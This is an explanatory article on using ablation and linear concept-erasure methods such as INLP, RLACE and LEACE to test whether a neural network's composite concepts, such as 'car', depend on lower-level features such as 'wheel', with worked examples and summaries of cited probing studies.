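# Testing by ablation whether a neural network's composite concepts depend on lower-level features

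## What the test asks

A neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets by correcting the network on one example after another. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows, so interpretability research tries to work them out by looking inside it. One recurring question is whether a network builds its concepts from simpler ones, as people do when they describe a car as a thing with wheels and windows. A network that labels photographs can tell cars from other things, and researchers can often find features inside it that correspond to wheels, but this doesn't show that it uses those features to recognise cars. An ablation test tries to find out by removing the wheel features while the network runs and checking how this affects its concept of a car.

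### Layers, activations and probes

A neural network processes its input in layers. In an image classifier, a photograph enters as a long list of numbers, each layer turns the list it receives into a new one, and the last layer produces a score for every possible label. The list a layer computes for a given input is called its activation. In the image classifier that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues studied in *Zoom In* (2020), each entry of an activation is the output of one neuron, which takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the previous layer's neurons and replaces any negative result with zero.

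Transformers, the design behind today's language models and many image models, keep a separate activation for each position in the input. Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, studied a transformer that divides an image into 196 square patches and passes 768 numbers for each patch through twelve blocks of computation. Transformers also have residual connections, which means that each block adds an update to the activation it received instead of replacing it. This can be written as h(next) = h + f(h), where h is the activation and f is the block's computation, which also uses the activations at other positions. The running total is called the residual stream. Whatever an early block adds to it can still be there ten blocks later, even if no block in between has used it.

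An activation of 768 numbers is a point in a space of 768 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a set of weights for adding up the numbers. Olah and colleagues made the deliberately speculative claim that a network's features correspond to such directions. If there is a wheel direction, activations for pictures with wheels lie further along it than activations for pictures without them.

The usual way to look for a feature's direction is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations and predicts a property of the input. A linear probe computes w·h + b, a weighted sum plus a constant, and predicts "wheel" when the result is above zero. Its weights w are the candidate direction. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of testing whether the first layer of a translation model carries information about whether its input is English or French. If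 a probe learns to sort the layer's activations correctly by language, the information is there. A powerful enough probe can also succeed by fitting noise, so Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, advise researchers to keep probes simple and compare them with probes trained on randomly assigned labels.

### The test in four steps

In this example, "car" is the composite concept and "wheel" is the constituent feature, the simpler property that the concept may depend on.

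1. Find the constituent feature. Train a probe for wheels on the activations of an early layer.
2. Edit it. Remove the wheel information from the activation, or change its value, and let the network run on from there.
3. Check the edit. Find out how much wheel information is left, and whether anything else has gone with it.
4. Measure the composite. Look at the network's score for "car", or at a car probe in a later layer.

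In its simplest form the removal in step 2 is a single subtraction: h′ = h − (h·w / w·w) w. Take an activation of just two numbers, h = (3, 4), and a wheel direction w = (1, 1). The weighted sum h·w is 7 and w·w is 2, so the edit subtracts 3.5 from each number and leaves (−0.5, 0.5). The weighted sum is now zero, as it will be for every other picture after the same edit, and the old probe can no longer tell pictures with wheels from pictures without. (More thorough erasure algorithms exist, because a network may hold the same information along several directions.)

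Reading the network's weights is more direct than ablation. Olah and colleagues did this for their classifier and saw how it builds a car detector from wheel and window detectors. But their work drew on thousands of hours of studying individual neurons, and some neurons are hard to interpret, such as one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. For ablation, a researcher needs only a way to find the feature and a way to remove it.

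### Readable is not the same as used

Step 1 is not enough on its own, because a probe shows only that it can extract the information, not that the network uses it. If one probe finds wheels in an early layer and another finds cars in a late one, ablation is still needed to test whether the car concept depends on the wheels. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on networks that control robots, grades claims about such signals from "a correlated signal can be extracted" up to "editing the signal steers the model". With only the weakest kind of evidence, the probe may not even be detecting the intended signal. For example, a probe for the location of a robot's target will score well by always giving the location of the red mug if the mug was the only target in the probe's training data.

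Networks also encode information that does not help with their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help. When they probed these networks with sentences in both tenses, the probes still identified the tense 78 to 83% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and accuracy was at most two points higher for networks trained on unrestricted pairs. Much of the probes' accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, it fell to between 61 and 63%, still well above chance.

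A probe can also do poorly on activations that the network uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, took a vision transformer trained to count black shapes on a grid and copied activations from one image's run into another's. In the last layers, a probe could tell the total count from a single patch containing a shape more than 90% of the time, but copying such a patch's activations from an image with a different count did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly on these patches, yet copying one's activations from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from one to two. A probe score alone therefore does not show whether the network uses the information. The images are artificial, but the pattern held over 20 pairs with various counts.

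In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a weaker form of the same result in a language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, that had to answer "True" or "False" to factual statements. They split the model's activations into about 16,000 candidate features and ranked these twice, once by how heavily a truth probe weights them and once by how sensitive the model's own answer is to them. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random features, so the probe's weights give some indication of which features the model uses, but a poor one.

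This approach goes back at least to Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), who proposed in *Amnesic Probing* removing a property from a network's activations and measuring how its behaviour changes. In their experiments on the language model BERT, a probe's accuracy at detecting a property was not correlated with how much performance on the task fell when that property was removed.

### What the order of the layers can show

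A more plausible argument relies on the depth at which concepts appear in the network. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, which introduced the TCAV method, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained linear classifiers for many concepts at every layer of an image classifier. The linear classifiers for colours were accurate throughout the network, while those for objects and other abstract concepts became more accurate in the higher layers. Kim and colleagues took this as confirmation that higher layers combine lower-level features to infer higher-level ones.

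The ordering has held up well. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) finds it in vision transformers, whose design does not force it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) also finds it there, based on 6,600 features labelled by hand. Gautam's thesis, *Investigating Auditory Concepts in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), reports a similar ordering for sound, with note names easiest to read from early layers and musical genre from deep ones, though the pattern is less sharp in a transformer.

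The order in which features appear across layers doesn't show that the network builds the later ones from the earlier ones. Suppose a network works out wheels from the pixels in two layers and cars from the same pixels in eight, by an entirely separate route. Its layer-by-layer probe accuracies could look just like those of a network that builds cars out of wheels. The order only rules out, roughly, that the network computes the simple feature from the complex one.

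Sanghavi's study shows how much such evidence can establish. The probes predicted whether each image patch contains an object boundary and how far away the surface in the patch is. Higher scores are better for boundaries, with 1 being perfect, while smaller errors are better for depth.

| Layer | Boundary score (average precision) | Depth error (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.456 | 1.127 |
| 3 | 0.817 | 1.076 |
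| 5 | 0.833 | 0.875 |
| 6 | 0.832 | 0.878 |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.875 |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.992 |

Sanghavi reports that boundaries are most readable at layer 5 and depth at layer 8, and interprets the gap as a spatial hierarchy. But the depth error is the same at both layers, to the millimetre. Boundaries do come first, by a layer or two, because at layer 3 they are almost as readable as they will ever be, while depth has hardly improved. The study does not test whether the network uses boundaries to work out depth. In its ablation, removing the depth probe's direction made that probe's error 49 to 165% worse, but this measures the same concept it removes, and Sanghavi acknowledges that it shows only what the probe relies on. The test described here would remove the boundary direction at layer 3 and measure depth at layer 5.

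In a second experiment, relevant to residual connections, Sanghavi replaced only the depth component of an activation at layer 8 with that of another image. The depth reading shifted 76% as much at layer 9 as at layer 8, and 18% as much at layer 12. The paper concludes that the network partly recomputes depth at each layer instead of just passing it along. That may be right, and it would matter a lot for ablation, since a later layer could then restore what an edit removed. But the figures do not prove it, because each layer has its own probe with its own direction. If the depth direction turns slightly between layers, the measured effect shrinks even when the residual stream carries the edit intact.

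Sometimes a probe can decode the simple feature through the complex one. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) tested whether probes could predict an object's typical colour from a network's activations for greyscale photographs. On kinds of object absent from its training data, the probe for one mid-sized network chose the correct colour out of ten 44% of the time, compared with 14% for always choosing the most common colour. In four of the five networks, the colour probe's prediction matched the typical colour of the object predicted by a separate probe in roughly 55 to 65% of cases. Some of this may come from texture and material, which remain visible in greyscale. But if a probe finds "yellow" in the activation for a grey banana, that "yellow" is at least partly a consequence of "banana", so treating it as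 a component of "banana" would reverse the direction of dependence.

### Three meanings of "depends on"

The sentence "car depends on wheel" can mean three things. The first is that people define cars as having wheels. This claim about language is contested (the philosopher Jerry Fodor held that most concepts have no such definitions), which is one reason experimenters like to invent categories with indisputable definitions, such as "a horizontal row of ovals". The second is that cars and wheels occur together in the data, which anyone can check by counting pictures, without examining the network. The third is that the network computes "car" from "wheel", and an ablation test addresses only this claim.

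A feature can be part of a concept's definition, correlate with the concept, or be used by a network to compute it, and any of these can happen without the others. Gautam retells a well-known case in which an image classifier mistook a husky for a wolf because there was snow in the picture. Snow is not part of what makes an animal a wolf, but it was common in the training photographs of wolves, and the classifier had learned to use it. A network can also ignore a defining feature. It might label cars by their outline or the road beneath them without using the wheels, even if the dictionary definition mentions wheels. A network may even need a feature that does not correlate with the concept at all. Suppose a category consists of pictures that contain an oval or a rectangle but not both, and each shape appears in half of the pictures, independently of the other. Knowing that a picture contains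 an oval doesn't help predict whether it belongs to the category, but no network can sort the pictures correctly without taking ovals into account.

In one positive case, Gautam trained a transformer to recognise musical genres and found directions for instruments in its middle layers, although it had never been given instrument labels. Adding the guitar direction to the model's activations made it more likely to classify a piece as rock or metal, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The direction for piano, which is not tied to a particular genre, had no clear effect. The guitar direction's similarity to the rock and metal direction probably does not explain the result, because the two were most alike in the early layers, where the intervention did almost nothing.

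### Necessary and sufficient

Barez and colleagues define two causal terms that apply directly to this test. A constituent feature is necessary for a composite concept if removing the constituent makes the composite disappear. It is sufficient if adding the constituent alone, in a run on an input that lacks it, makes the composite appear. Necessity and sufficiency are relative to a layer and a set of inputs, and in real networks they are matters of degree. For example, removing a constituent of "car" lowers the score for "car", but rarely to zero.

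Ablation tests whether a composite concept needs a lower-level feature, and the result depends on how the network combines its features. Olah and colleagues found circuits that behave like the logical operations AND and OR. If a car detector needs both wheels and windows, wheels are necessary but not sufficient, and deleting the wheel feature stops the detector from responding. If either is sufficient, wheels are not necessary in a picture that shows both, so deleting the wheel feature changes nothing, even though the network computes "car" partly from wheels. This is why Barez and colleagues warn that a network may use the removed information even if its performance is unchanged. Unchanged performance shows only that the network could do without that information on those inputs. To detect the OR case, an experimenter has to delete both features together, or delete the wheel feature and test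 on pictures where no windows are visible.

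## Choosing the concepts, the data and the layers

Removing a constituent leaves some composite concepts almost intact even though the network computes them from it, and damages others even though the network never uses the constituent. The outcome depends on the concepts, the data and the layer, so it helps to work out beforehand what results to expect if the composite depends on the constituent and if it doesn't.

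### Serial, parallel and mixed wiring

For example, "horizontal row of ovals" is a composite concept, and "oval" is one of its constituents. In a serial wiring, the network detects ovals, then uses that feature to compute "row of ovals". In a parallel wiring, it computes both concepts separately from the input, and its output relies only on the composite. In a mixed wiring, it computes the composite partly from the oval feature and partly by another route. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) raises the serial and parallel wirings as possible explanations for its results with invented shape categories.

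| Layer of the removal | Serial | Parallel | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the composite appears | Composite falls to its floor | No effect | Composite falls partway |
| Where it appears | Partial fall, if later layers are still adding to it | Side damage only | Smaller partial fall |
| After it appears | Side damage only | Side damage only | Side damage only |

The floor is the accuracy still possible after the network loses one constituent and keeps the others. Side damage is harm the edit does directly to the composite because the constituent and the composite overlap in the activation. Only removing the constituent at a layer before the composite appears can clearly distinguish the wirings. Even then, a partial fall in accuracy is ambiguous, because a serial network will also show one if the edit leaves some of the constituent behind.

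The "no effect" in the parallel column applies only to removing a particular encoding of the constituent, usually the one that a probe has found. No network can recognise rows of ovals without information that distinguishes ovals from rectangles, so every layer before the composite appears must carry that information in some form, if only as edges and curves. Removing all of it would destroy the composite under all three wirings. A parallel result therefore means only that the network does not use the encoding that was removed.

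If the wiring is serial, changing a feature instead of removing it should also change the concepts that depend on it. Suppose someone shows a model a flag and asks for the country's capital. If the model identifies the country first, swapping the country in its activations should swap the capital in its answer. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, edited intermediate concepts in models that answer questions about images and found that this can redirect answers that take several steps of reasoning.

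### A worked example

Let A and B be two features, each present in half of the inputs, independently of each other. All four combinations are then equally common. The composite C could be "A and B" or "A or B but not both" (XOR).

| A | B | A AND B | A XOR B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For C = A AND B, the covariance of A and C is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The product is 1 only in the last row, so its average is 1/4, and the covariance is 1/4 − (1/2 × 1/4) = 1/8. A yes/no feature with frequency p has variance p(1 − p), which is 1/4 for A and 3/16 for C. The correlation is therefore (1/8) / √(1/4 × 3/16) = 1/√3, or 0.577.

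Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) explain in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that an edit makes A undetectable to every linear probe exactly when the edited activation has zero covariance with A. An entry of the activation that stores C has a covariance of 1/8 with A, so the edit has to change that entry too. Blanking only the entry that stores A would not be enough, because a probe that reads only C can still predict A correctly 75% of the time.

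How much erasing A damages C depends on what else the layer holds. If it holds only B and C, the smallest edit that erases A replaces C with B/2, leaving only the information B carries about the composite. If the layer also stores A separately, the smallest edit subtracts half of A from C (plus a constant). The gap between the value for "composite present" and the nearest value for "composite absent" then shrinks from 1 to 0.5, which will reduce accuracy if the activations are noisy. Erasing A from a layer that already holds C causes this damage whether the network computed C from A or directly from the pixels. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced a widely used erasure method, contains a similar case, in which one entry stores the sum of two features and erasing one of them with the smallest possible edit leaves only the other.

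Holsteg and colleagues propose an edit that erases one concept while preserving the activation's covariance with another. It can protect a composite that the layer already represents, but it is a poor choice for a layer before the composite is computed. If that layer represents only A and B, and the edit must erase A while preserving the covariance with "A and B", the only solution is to overwrite A with a copy of B. Later layers then receive a false value for A instead of no value.

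The floor is the best balanced accuracy the network can reach if it has lost A completely and kept B. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on inputs with and without the composite. If the network answers "composite present" whenever B is present, it is right for every input with the composite and for two of the three equally common combinations without it, which gives (1 + 2/3) / 2 = 5/6. No other strategy does better, because answering "present" with probability p when B is present and q when it is absent gives 1/2 + (p − q)/3, which is highest at p = 1 and q = 0.

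So a fall from 100% to 83% can mean that the composite has lost everything A contributed. An experimenter who expected such a loss to bring the score down to 50% would report a weak dependence. Plain accuracy is even less informative, because a network that has lost A but kept B would score 75%, and a network that has lost both could get the same score by always answering "absent".

Neither problem arises when C = A XOR B. The product of A and C is 1 only in the third row, so their covariance is 1/4 − (1/2 × 1/2) = 0, and linearly erasing A can leave C intact. The floor is 1/2 because knowing B does not help predict C when A is unknown.

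That makes XOR the cleaner test, but few concepts that people use have this form. The composite may also be only a by-product. In *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies a toy network for computing ANDs, a linear readout can also recover the XOR of two inputs, though it needs much larger weights than a readout of one input. An XOR composite should therefore be something the network has to get right in its output, not just something a probe can find.

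Two adjustments help with conjunctions, which are far more common. The first is to fit the erasure on all four combinations but score the composite C only on inputs that contain B. In those inputs, C is present exactly when A is, so the floor drops to 1/2. Fitting the erasure on only those inputs would be a mistake, because A and C would then be perfectly correlated. The second is to give every combination its own name, as Lovering and Pavlick did. If a category's name depends on which of three layouts the input has, as well as on other features, a network that has lost the layout should get that part of the name right a third of the time and the rest as often as before.

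### Correlations that sampling can and cannot remove

A and the composite "A and B" are correlated in any set of inputs where both vary. By definition, every input with the composite contains A, so the correlation could be zero only if every input without the composite also contained A, and then A would not vary.

Other correlations are accidents of the data, like the snow in photographs of wolves, and subsampling can remove them. Suppose a collection has 900 wolves with snow and 100 without, and 100 huskies with snow and 900 without. Keeping 100 photographs of each combination leaves 400 in which snow is uncorrelated with the animal. However, the rarest combination limits the size of the dataset, and if a combination never occurs, subsampling can't help.

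Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) give a small example of that last situation in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*. In an imaginary language, the only verb forms are "goes", used 70% of the time, and "walk", used 30%. Each verb has only one number, singular or plural, so removing all information about number also removes the information about which verb it is. To avoid this, they recombine the parts of the activations that encode number and verb as if the two were independent, and measure the remaining information on these artificial activations.

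Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show that removing a concept can damage a classifier that doesn't use it, if the concept is correlated with the label in the data used for the removal. In one task, the classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept to remove was the presence of negation words such as "never". They trained the classifier on examples that all had the same value for negation, so that it wouldn't learn to rely on negation. Then they repeatedly trained a probe for negation and deleted the direction it found. The classifier's accuracy fell to chance unless the negation and contradiction labels agreed in exactly half of the examples used for the removal, because with correlated labels the probes also picked up features of contradiction. Someone running an ablation test on the correlated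 data would have wrongly concluded that the classifier depended on negation.

Kumar and colleagues obtain a clean probe for one label by training it on examples that all have the same value of the other label. This works when the correlation between the labels is accidental, but holding a composite fixed makes its features correlated. Among inputs without "A and B", the features A and B have a correlation of −0.5, since they never occur together, so a probe for A will learn something about B. Among inputs without "A XOR B", A and B always have the same value. It is better to balance the four combinations of A and B and let the composite vary.

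Balancing also requires labels for the features to be balanced, and the same labels are useful later for checking what else the edit damaged. *MANCE* (2026) uses a dataset of 40 attributes. After erasing one, it measures the damage separately for the five attributes most correlated with it and the five least correlated. Someone who labels only the constituent and the composite can't run this check.

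### Minimal pairs and unseen combinations

Artificial images don't need to be subsampled, because the experimenter decides what goes into them. Lovering and Pavlick drew 1,000 random sets of positions and sizes, and rendered each set once for every combination of the features they were studying. This produced minimal pairs, which are images that differ only in one chosen feature and whatever follows directly from it. If a network treats the two images in a pair differently, neither size nor position can be the reason. The equivalent in text is to change a single word, though English grammar can force a second change. For example, changing "kids" to "kid" in "the kids walk the dog" also requires changing "walk" to "walks".

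Probes also need to be tested on combinations that were absent from their training data. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* describes the basic version, which is to train a decoder to tell circles from triangles using only red shapes, then test it on blue ones. If it fails, it hasn't found a general direction for shape. *Compressed Computation* points out one way this can happen. "A" and "A XOR B" have the same value on inputs without B and opposite values on inputs with B, so a probe trained only on inputs without B may find a mixture of the two.

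In Lovering and Pavlick's experiment, probes were more than 99% accurate on the combinations in their training data. On new combinations, they were only about 75% accurate when their training data paired each value of the feature with a single category, and did better when it paired each value with many. An ablation based on a probe trained on only one category per value may remove "oval in a row" but not "oval in a ring". Training the probe on most combinations and testing it on the rest guards against this. The same split is worth using for the erasure.

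### Natural photographs

Photographs offer neither independent features nor exact pairs, but two recent datasets partly compensate for this. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides outlines of object parts for all 1,000 categories of ImageNet, the standard collection for training image classifiers. It covers 100 photographs per category and has 406,364 outlines in total. An older dataset, PACO, has more outlines but covers only 75 categories. Li and colleagues took the lists of parts from the Wikidata knowledge base where it had them, and otherwise asked volunteers which parts mattered for recognising the object.

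The part outlines must together cover the whole object, so a car with no outlined wheel should be one whose wheels are out of view. This lets an experimenter look for rare combinations, such as cars without visible wheels, and pool wheels from different vehicles to train a wheel probe that doesn't simply detect cars. Some categories are useless for this purpose, such as flatworms, which have no obvious parts and are outlined only as whole animals. More seriously, all the photographs come from ImageNet's training set, so most ImageNet classifiers have already seen them with their labels. They may recognise a car without visible wheels in these photographs but miss one in a new photograph.

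*MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to minimal pairs. It contains 452 pairs of photographs, each an original and a copy with one essential part removed, such as a bicycle's handlebar. The researchers removed about two thirds of the parts with a generative image editor and the rest with a manual eraser. Three people who did not know which images had been edited were asked whether the part was visible, and they answered correctly for 98% of the edited images. No part occurs more than seven times, so the collection is suitable for testing a network but not for training a probe for a part such as the handlebar.

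The edits also leave traces. In one model, a linear probe distinguished edited photographs from originals with a score of 0.87 after the very first layer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe restricted to a region far from the missing part did as well as one restricted to the part's own region (0.734 against 0.727). Such a probe may have learned to detect the editing software. A sensible control would be to use the same software to remove something irrelevant, like a sticker on the frame. The 452 pairs come from only 175 photographs, so Luo and colleagues kept all versions of a photograph together in either the training data or the test data.

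Deleting a part from the picture also does not guarantee that the network no longer represents it. The nine models that Luo and colleagues tested correctly classified the part as missing in only 40 to 70% of the edited photographs, and classified it as visible in the rest. A model that infers the handlebar from the bicycle may well still have a "handlebar" feature in its activations after the handlebar is deleted. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) address the same problem for whole objects in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*. They removed each object, filled the gap with plausible background, and kept only the 2,248 of 6,403 objects that all three of their models named in the original picture and none named in the altered one.

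### Choosing the layer

The constituent has to be removed after it becomes readable and before the composite does. Probing for both concepts at every layer will show whether such a window exists. In Sanghavi's study of boundaries and depth, the window was only one or two layers wide. There may be no window if both concepts become readable at the same layer.

Editing at too late a layer can easily produce a false negative. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that the effect of an edit to the language model Llama 3.1 8B depends on the layer where it is made. Inserting concept vectors at all layers scored 0.56 on the paper's measure of causal effect.

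| Layers edited | Causal effect |
|---|---|
| All | 0.56 |
| 1–10 | 0.40 |
| 12–21 | 0.04 |
| 21–30 | 0.002 |

One possible reason, which the paper suggests, is that the layers before the edit had already passed the information on. Someone who tried only layers 12 to 21 might have concluded that the model hardly uses these concepts. Repeating the removal at every layer in the window is therefore safer than picking the layer where the probe does best, since that layer may come after the model has used the concept.

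### Choosing the positions

Because information moves between positions in a transformer, removing "wheel" from the patches that show the wheels may leave it available elsewhere.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues measured this for whole objects. In their models, an image encoder passes activations, called tokens, to a language model. The researchers replaced some of these tokens with an average token. The table gives the percentage of objects that the models still named.

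| Tokens replaced | LLaVA 7B | LLaVA 13B | InternVL3.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 65.3 | 83.3 |
| Random 16% of the image | 56.4 | 63.9 | 83.0 |
| The object's own | 19.4 | 31.4 | 33.2 |
| Object and one ring of neighbours | 11.3 | 15.1 | 23.7 |
| Object and two rings | 10.6 | 12.5 | 20.7 |

Most, but not all, of the information is in the object's own tokens. Guesses from the background probably don't explain the rest, because the photographs were selected to prevent such guesses. Some of the information has probably spread to neighbouring tokens inside the image encoder. The replaced tokens may also form a hole in the shape of the object, which could reveal what the object is until the rings blur the outline.

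InternVL receives each image twice, as a small overview and as detailed tiles. Removing the object's tokens from the overview lowered accuracy by 9.5 points, from the tiles by 6.6, and from both by 50.1. Schaumlöffel and colleagues call this synergy rather than redundancy. But for naming objects, it looks like the OR case described earlier, because either view is nearly enough on its own.

Kumar and Jain (2026), in *Object Context Leaves a Halo*, looked for this kind of spreading in DINOv2, a family of vision transformers. They ran the same patch through the network twice, once as part of the whole photograph and once as part of a smaller crop, and measured how much its activation changed. In the versions of DINOv2 with register tokens (extra positions that belong to no patch), the activations of background patches within about 16 pixels of an object changed 8 to 20% more than those of distant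 background patches at the same place in the image. The difference was largest in the middle layers and shrank towards the output. In the versions without register tokens, the difference disappeared once they controlled for position. Some of the nearest patches may contain a few pixels of the object, so the true effect could be smaller.

An object part's location in the image may be a poor guide to the right positions in a network's activations. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) applied the same method for finding named concepts to convolutional networks, whose activations keep the spatial layout of the image, and to a vision transformer. The concepts for parts lined up with the parts in the convolutional networks, but in the transformer they were spread over many patches, often in the background or along the object's outline. Only some of the transformer's concepts based on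 colour or texture stayed in place. This may be because the method suits transformers less well, as the paper suggests.

It is safer to edit every position first and narrow the edit only if the composite responds. If the composite survives an edit at the wheels alone, the network may be getting the "wheel" feature from positions on the road next to them. Each narrower edit also needs a comparison with an edit at the same number of random positions. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) makes this comparison when it removes objects to test whether a model needs them to judge spatial relations.

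## Removing a feature from a layer

After choosing the concepts, inputs and layer, the experimenter decides how to remove the lower-level feature. Methods range in precision from overwriting whole neurons to changing an activation only as much as needed to prevent linear probes from detecting the feature.

### Overwriting neurons

If one neuron seems to carry the feature, the experimenter can overwrite its output. Suppose a wheel neuron outputs 12 for pictures with wheels and 10 for pictures without, and half the pictures have wheels. Zero ablation sets the output to 0 for every picture. The later layers have never received a value near 0 from this neuron, so they may fail because the value is unusual rather than because wheel information is missing. Mean ablation sets the output to 11, which is much closer to normal. Resampling ablation copies the neuron's output from another picture chosen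 at random, so the later layers always receive a normal value, but half the time it doesn't match whether the current picture has wheels.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) uses resampling in a stricter procedure called causal scrubbing. The researcher states a hypothesis about what a part of the network represents, then replaces that part's activations with those from inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If a neuron represents only whether a picture contains a wheel, swapping its output between two pictures with wheels should not reduce the network's performance. The researcher measures how much of the original performance remains after the swaps.

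Overwriting a neuron removes every feature it represents, which is a problem for neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as one that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It also leaves intact any copy of the feature in other neurons. Most ablation tests therefore remove directions in the layer's activation space instead.

### Projecting out one direction, or many

If the direction w has length 1, the subtraction given earlier simplifies to h′ = h − (h·w)w. If w comes from a probe, this edit disables that probe, but a new probe trained on the edited activations often still detects the feature.

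An example from *LEACE* shows why. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 if the picture shows windows and −1 if it doesn't. The second is the sum of that window value and a wheel value, which is also 1 or −1. A probe can recover the wheel value exactly by subtracting the first entry from the second, so the probe's direction is (−1, 1). The table shows how several edits change the activations for the four kinds of picture, which are equally common. The last column gives the mean squared length of each edit.

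| Edit | Both | Windows only | Wheels only | Neither | Best linear probe for wheels | Size of edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −2) | 100% | 0 |
| One probe direction | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1.5, −1.5) | 75% | 0.5 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 50% | 3 |
| RLACE or mean projection | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 50% | 2 |
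| LEACE | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | 50% | 1 |

After the probe's direction is removed, a new probe that predicts "wheels" whenever the entries are above 1 is right for three of the four kinds of picture.

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear probe, projects out its direction, trains another probe on the result, and continues until no probe beats guessing the most common label. The directions are at right angles to each other, so the combined edit is h′ = h − (h·w₁)w₁ − (h·w₂)w₂ − … In one experiment, 35 rounds of INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at separating word vectors associated with men from those associated with women from 100% to 49.3%.

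INLP removes far more than it needs to. In the two-entry example, its second round removes everything left, including the windows. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) trace this to the kind of probe that INLP usually trains, whose direction depends mostly on the examples near the boundary between the classes. They also found that the extra rounds behave much like random deletion. When they removed gender with a single well-chosen projection and then applied random projections, the word vectors changed in the same ways as under INLP.

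### Finding the right direction

RLACE, from Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, searches for the direction whose removal does the most harm to the best possible probe. It treats this as a game between a probe with weights θ and a projection P that removes a fixed number of directions:

min over θ, max over P, of the sum of loss(y, θ·Ph)

Here y is the correct label, and the loss penalizes wrong predictions. Training alternates between improving the probe and changing the projection to make the probe worse. RLACE also allows blends of projections to make the search easier.

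Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues compared two methods of removing a feature, INLP and RLACE, on BERT's activations for short biographies. A linear probe could predict the person's gender from these activations with 99.3% accuracy. Removing one INLP direction left this at 99.0%. Removing one RLACE direction lowered it to 52.5%, about chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession hardly changed (79.1% to 78.9%). INLP had to remove about 100 directions for the same effect, and profession accuracy fell to 71.9%. RLACE's drawback is that its optimisation is slow.

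Mean projection avoids the optimisation. Haghighatkhah and colleagues set w to the difference between the average activation with the feature and the average without it, scaled to length 1, and project it out once. In the example, the average is (0, 1) with wheels and (0, −1) without, so the edit sets the second entry to zero. A feature with n possible values needs n − 1 projections. For gender in word vectors, one mean projection had the same effect as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP.

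However, mean projection can give later layers false information. Suppose a later layer of the example network computes the wheel value as the original probe did, by subtracting the first entry from the second. After mean projection, it gets −1 for every picture with windows and 1 for every picture without them. An ablation test would then measure the effect of a misleading wheel signal instead of a missing one.

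### LEACE

LEACE stands for least-squares concept erasure. Its formula is

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

where μ is the average activation. The matrix W "whitens" the activations, which means that it rescales them to have equal variance in every direction and no correlations between entries. P keeps only the directions in which the whitened activations covary with the feature, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The result is the part of the activation that LEACE subtracts.

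For a yes/no feature, the formula reduces to something simpler:

h′ = h − d (a·(h − μ)) / (a·d)

Here d is the difference between the two class means, and a = Σ⁺d, where Σ⁺ is the (pseudo)inverse of the activations' covariance matrix, is the direction of the best least-squares probe. LEACE measures the feature along a but subtracts along d, whereas the other projections use one direction for both. In the example, a is (−1, 1), up to scale, and d is (0, 2). For a picture with both wheels and windows, a·h is 1 and a·d is 2, so LEACE subtracts half of d and turns (1, 2) into (1, 1). A later layer that subtracts the first entry from the second then gets 0 for every picture, but the presence of windows can still be read from the activations.

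*LEACE* also proves that such an edit succeeds, in the sense that no linear probe can beat a constant guess under any convex loss, exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the feature. Convex losses include squared error and log loss, the usual losses for training probes. By Jensen's inequality, a linear probe's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class's average activation. If the classes share one average, the probe makes the same prediction there for all of them, so always guessing that prediction does at least as well as the probe. If the averages differ, a probe whose guess varies slightly along the difference can achieve a lower log loss than any constant guess.

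Mean projection also satisfies this condition, but LEACE makes the smallest average change of any edit that does so by multiplying the activation by a matrix and adding a constant.

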